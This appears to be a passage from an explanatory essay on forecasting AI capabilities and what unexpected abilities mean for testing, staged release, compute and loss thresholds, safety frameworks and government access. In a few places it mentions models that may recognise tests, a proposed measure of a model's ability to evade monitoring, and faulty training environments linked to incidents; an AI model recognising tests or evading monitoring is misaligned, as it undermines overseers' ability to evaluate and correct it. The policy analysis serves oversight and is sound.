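It is harder to say whether insiders forecast better. Todd finds that the leaders of AI companies were the main group to be too optimistic, and only slightly. Events they predicted in six months usually took six to eighteen. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is much harsher. Four of the five prominent predictions it had settled by September 2026 had failed, including three by heads of AI companies: that by the end of 2025 AI would write 90 per cent of code, that it would be smarter than any human, and that AI agents would join the workforce.

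The two verdicts differ partly because the ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss. It also tracks only the most attention-grabbing claims, which company heads have a commercial reason to make. Working inside an AI company didn't help much with forecasting mathematics. OpenAI's own staff couldn't tell in advance what level of loss would bring solutions to open problems. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the breakthrough, which he did in July 2025.

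### Disagreement in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the tasks, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming this happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Multiplying the experts' figures gives roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050 and a 20 per cent chance by 2039.

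The panel also predicted the longest 80 per cent time horizon any model would reach by the end of 2026. Experts predicted 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Superforecasters were no longer the more cautious group. They expected a model to handle eight-hour tasks at that reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected.

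Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 91 per cent of Anthropic's staff think AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of US adults. More than half the staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, while only 5 per cent of US workers expect the same of theirs.

A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that the 10,980 adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees surveyed in August largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about how fast it would improve. The employees may know about stronger unreleased models, or they may have joined Anthropic because they already expected fast progress, and the survey can't separate these explanations. The forecasts will also be hard to score in 2030 because the percentages show how many people expect a discovery,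 not how confident each of them is. A yes could mean anything from 51 per cent to near certainty.

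## What the two explanations imply for testing, release and regulation

Forecasts of AI abilities have sometimes been wrong by years, so developers and governments need rules that work even when nobody knows what the next model will be able to do. The two explanations lead to different rules. If abilities arrive with scale, developers need to be careful during training, but if a model already has abilities that nobody has found, someone has to keep testing for them as long as people can use it.

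### Testing in small steps

A developer that tests only the finished model may find out too late that a dangerous ability appeared halfway through training. It can instead save copies during training and test each one. If a new model will use ten times as much compute as the last, testing at every doubling and again at the end takes four tests, and the model in training never uses more than twice the compute of the latest one tested.

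Testing saved copies of the model also avoids a weakness of forecasts from small models. Zhao and colleagues found that identical training runs can succeed or fail by chance, so a small model's result may not carry over to the run the developer is worried about, whereas a saved copy comes from that run. Ordinary prompts would still miss some abilities, since Park and colleagues' image generators had an ability well before prompts could bring it out. The developer should therefore fine-tune each copy a little before testing it.

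Even then, people may later invent techniques that get more out of the model. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at training compute *D*, the developer tests each time compute grows by a factor *r*, and later techniques are worth a *g*-fold increase in compute. Safeguards should then be in place by the time compute reaches

$$\frac{D}{r\,g}.$$

With tests at every doubling, that is a tenth of *D* if *g* = 5 and a fortieth if *g* = 20. Davidson and colleagues found that most single techniques have a *g* above 5.

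Nobody knows *D* for an ability that no model has shown, so in practice the margin has to be based on an easier version of the dangerous task. That requires a test hard enough to show partial progress. There was no such public test for turning software flaws into attacks until after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

### Widening the search

Training in smaller steps doesn't help a developer find an ability that the model already has but the tests don't cover. To find it, the developer needs a larger and more varied group of people to search before and after release, and it has to repeat old tests when someone invents a better technique. It should also be able to undo the release. A company that offers a model through an API can add a filter, restrict who uses the model or withdraw it, but it can't do any of this to weights that people have already downloaded.

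A careful developer could test during training and widen access too. The conflict is over access itself, because some of the people searching will want to misuse what they find. Suppose users run a million trials a day and a dangerous ability shows up in one trial in 100,000, or ten times a day. If one user in 1,000 is malicious and searches no harder than the rest, an honest user will almost certainly find it first. The danger then depends on how long the ability stays available:

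| Type of release | Time until the developer fixes it | Chance that a malicious user finds it in that time |
|---|---|---|
| API | 1 day | 1% |
| API | 30 days | 26% |
| Downloadable weights | No fix (figure for one year) | 97% |

The real odds are probably worse, because malicious users deliberately look for harmful abilities. The table also assumes that honest users report their discoveries privately rather than posting them online, where any malicious user could immediately see them.

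Giving vetted testers limited access before release improves the chance of finding the same ability before the public can use it. If they ran 10,000 trials a day, they would have a 95 per cent chance of finding it within 30 days. That figure holds only if their trials are independent, and a small group may all overlook the same approach.

### The case for regulating a model's whole life

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, use both explanations to argue for new laws. Their argument has three premises:

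1. A highly capable model may have dangerous abilities that nobody predicted or detected.
2. Developers can't reliably prevent people from misusing a model after release, least of all through abilities they don't know about.
3. Abilities spread quickly, because companies publish weights, rivals reproduce results and thieves steal models.

They conclude that rules must cover a model's development, its release and what happens afterwards. Rules for particular uses, such as policing or running power stations, would not cover a criminal who gets a dangerous ability from a general-purpose chatbot.

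They call the first premise the unexpected capabilities problem. They cite sudden jumps in test scores to support it but acknowledge that researchers dispute these jumps. The premise holds even without them, because there are too many tasks to test and users keep finding better techniques after release.

Anderljung and colleagues want governments to help set safety standards, require companies to report on their most advanced models, and enforce the standards, possibly through licences. How a company may release a model would depend on the model's assessed risk. If testers found no severe risk but remained notably uncertain, the company would keep the weights from high-risk parties and watch for new techniques, perhaps for 12 months, before treating the model as safe.

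A year of access would have been long enough to make several of the best-documented discoveries. Users found step-by-step reasoning about a month after GPT-3's API opened, and nine months after GPT-4o's release, researchers reported that it behaved oddly after fine-tuning. But it took years after GPT-3's release for a user to discover that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction, and there may be slower discoveries that nobody has made yet.

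One objection is that licences protect established companies. The paper's 24 authors, who include staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, concede that regulation can strengthen incumbents and that badly designed rules could hold back safety research. They suggest subsidies for smaller firms.

A deeper objection is that the first premise undermines the scheme. To release a model without restrictions, a company must show that severe harm is extremely unlikely even after substantial later improvements. If tests can't rule out hidden abilities, no model would qualify. Anderljung and colleagues partly answer this by counting an ability as dangerous only if the model makes harm significantly more likely than it would be without the model. A weak model could then qualify even if nobody knew everything it could do. The objection is much harder to answer for a model well ahead of everything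 else available.

### Open weights and release in stages

Defenders of open weights can use the access explanation as their main argument. Anyone with the weights has the deepest access to the model itself, and no company can suspend their account. Many of the academic papers that Bucknall and Trager reviewed relied on open-weight models. Anderljung and colleagues agree that open models make academic research possible and help the public hold developers accountable.

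The defenders can also argue that secrecy gains little time. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a model that outperformed it. A research group released an equivalent of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, after two years. When Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model in 2023, other people posted them online within a week.

The best reply is that a delay can be very valuable. Security researchers keep a new flaw secret while the software's maker repairs it, and Anderljung and colleagues recommend treating dangerous abilities the same way. Anthropic did roughly this when it gave Mythos Preview first to organisations that needed to fix their software. A company that waits can still publish the weights later, but it can't take them back once they are published. This argument supports delaying release, but not keeping weights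 secret for ever.

By releasing a model in stages, a company tries to learn what many users can discover about it without losing control. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has said that a company must "deploy it to a million people before you discover some of the things" a model can do. A company that offers its model through an API can add users gradually and stop if something goes wrong.

Critics of staged release can reply that the company decides who gets access, and it may choose people who are unlikely to embarrass it. The restrictions on Mythos Preview kept most outsiders from checking how much better it was than older models. Offering a model only through an API also doesn't completely prevent others from copying its abilities. In 2023 Stanford researchers spent less than $600 training a LLaMA model on answers from one of OpenAI's models to try to recreate ChatGPT.

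The two sides disagree more about releasing model weights than about letting outsiders query models. In a survey of 51 experts that Anderljung and colleagues cite, 84 per cent agreed that leading developers should give independent researchers API access. For models well ahead of any that people can already download, the case for starting with an API seems stronger, because mistakes can still be corrected. That reason largely disappears once models with similar abilities are freely available.

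### Thresholds of training compute

If abilities come with scale, the simplest rule is to regulate models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. A company knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before starting it, so the rule applies even if nobody has anticipated a particular ability. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶, which Anderljung and colleagues suggested in 2023 as a threshold that perhaps no model had yet reached.

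Better training methods have since made the California threshold less effective, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models didn't reach it. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most companies, which makes the recommendation more credible.

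The higher threshold may still catch the most capable models. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that McCandlish said "most" models, so Mythos and Fable may have used more compute. backslashN is more worried about international agreements that would depend on monitoring large computing centres. If 10²⁶ FLOP, including post-training, is enough for a leading model, a dangerous one might soon come from a centre too small to monitor.

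A fixed compute threshold goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in a little over three years.

Compute thresholds also barely reflect improvements made after pretraining. For example, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP falls just under the EU threshold. Fine-tuning it with 1 per cent more compute brings the total to about 9.1 × 10²⁴, still under the threshold. But if the fine-tuning helps as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, the model performs like one trained with 4.5 × 10²⁵, well over the threshold.

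Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that AI laws rest largely on the assumption that progress comes from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to models that reason at length before answering. The compute a model uses to answer questions doesn't count towards its training total. Epoch AI found that progress sped up around the time these models appeared.

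Training compute is still an easy way for a regulator to decide which models to examine first. But falling below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold shows only that a model's training run was fairly small. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

### A common limit on loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed limits based on pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. His reasoning follows the scale explanation: "the main way new surprising capabilities emerge is by progress on compression", meaning better prediction of text. Developers would agree not to train models below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor AI well enough, for instance by finding a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. Pachocki also expects models to become better at recognising tests, which would make it harder to rely on testing alone.

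Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on loss would account for better pretraining methods, but neither would capture what post-training adds. Ivanov's estimate for open-weight models suggests that if companies were held to a fixed loss, their models would still improve about half as fast as before. Kaplan objects that such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable.

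凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports two more of Kaplan's objections. A company could avoid the limit at almost no cost by changing its training so that the measured loss got worse but the model didn't. Companies would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce behaviour that people didn't intend. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this kind of training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

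The companies would also have to agree on how to measure loss. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. That lowers their loss per token, so a common limit could stop an Anthropic model while allowing an OpenAI model that predicted text at least as well. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this if everyone used the same text.

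OpenAI employees replied that the essay wasn't a specific proposal and that such adjustments would be easy. The two companies seem to disagree less than their exchange suggests. Pachocki had written of limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", while the objection about post-training applies to limits based on perplexity alone. Kaplan suggested adding measures of a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

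Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, raises a problem that better measurement wouldn't solve. Companies could keep inventing better training methods while they waited at the limit. Once the limit was lifted, or someone stole the methods, the next model could be a very large step forward, which testing in small steps is meant to prevent. He would rather cap compute or require a delay before companies use a new model.

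Pachocki can't say which abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, so it is also unclear where the limit should be. Loss might work better as a timetable for tests than as a ceiling. Since February 2026, OpenAI's loss has fallen by 0.01 about every 23 days. If a rule required a full round of tests after each such fall, OpenAI would run three rounds between the internal model's loss of 0.732 and 0.70, the top of Pachocki's range.

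### Company promises and government access

Most leading developers have published safety frameworks, which describe the tests they will run and what they will do if a model's capabilities reach a dangerous level. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared 12 of them with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every point would have scored 54 per cent.

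The frameworks are weakest on unexpected capabilities. Most scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because they concentrate on categories chosen in advance, such as biological weapons and computer attacks. Such a list can work for dangers that people already expect. For example, in August 2026 OpenAI announced early evidence that its unreleased Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for computer security in its framework, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The framework would have no such level for a danger outside its list.

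Stelling and colleagues say that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous abilities may arise unexpectedly. They also say that companies should recheck their safeguards as outsiders develop better software around a model. But many companies promise only that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause. The study scores written commitments, so a company's practice could be better or worse than its score.

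The law is beginning to give these documents some force. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires them to give regulators a framework. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation, though it is unclear what counts as one. The fines may encourage companies to promise less, because vague promises are hard to break.

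In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The legal publication Lawfare described the result in October as a de facto licensing system. With the full 30 days, government testers who ran 10,000 trials a day would probably find an ability that shows up once in 100,000 trials, but at 1,000 a day they would have only a 26 per cent chance. They couldn't test techniques that nobody had invented yet, and they would get access only after training, when the model would already have passed any threshold of scale.

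A voluntary accord followed in September. Six companies agreed to internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that the audits are to be independent and that President Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Auditors could help with both kinds of surprise if they can test models during training and again after release.

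### Models that stay inside the company

Access before release does not help if the company never releases the model. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, based on more than two dozen sources, that many staff at the two companies doubt their strongest models can ever be released safely. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can*, lists the three options under discussion: keeping such models for internal use, offering narrower products to a limited group of outsiders, or stopping the training of more powerful ones.

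Using a model only inside the company keeps any dangerous abilities away from criminals unless they steal it. But if abilities arrive with scale, part of the danger begins as soon as the company trains and runs the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of one model revealed failures that the company's tests had missed. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

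If the access explanation is right, keeping a model secret has another drawback, because customers and independent researchers can't discover its capabilities. Employees and their AI agents may run millions of trials, but mostly on the company's own work. A chemist or a burglar might try something that wouldn't occur to a programmer. Releasing narrower products built on the model would give some outsiders access, but they could discover only what those products let them try.

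That leaves internal tests and invited evaluators. SB 53 helps a little by requiring published frameworks to cover internal use. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organisations, with access to systems and data comparable to that of its own risk teams. The evaluators would check safety practices and report incidents.

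This would let outside testers look much deeper than any customer can. They could test saved copies during training and check whether the developer had trained a model for a skill that it later called unexpected. Anderljung and colleagues add that outside testers need expertise and enough time and money, and that their results should be published or sent to a regulator. A few evaluators still can't replace a million users, so a company that keeps its best models to itself should choose evaluators from many fields and change them regularly.
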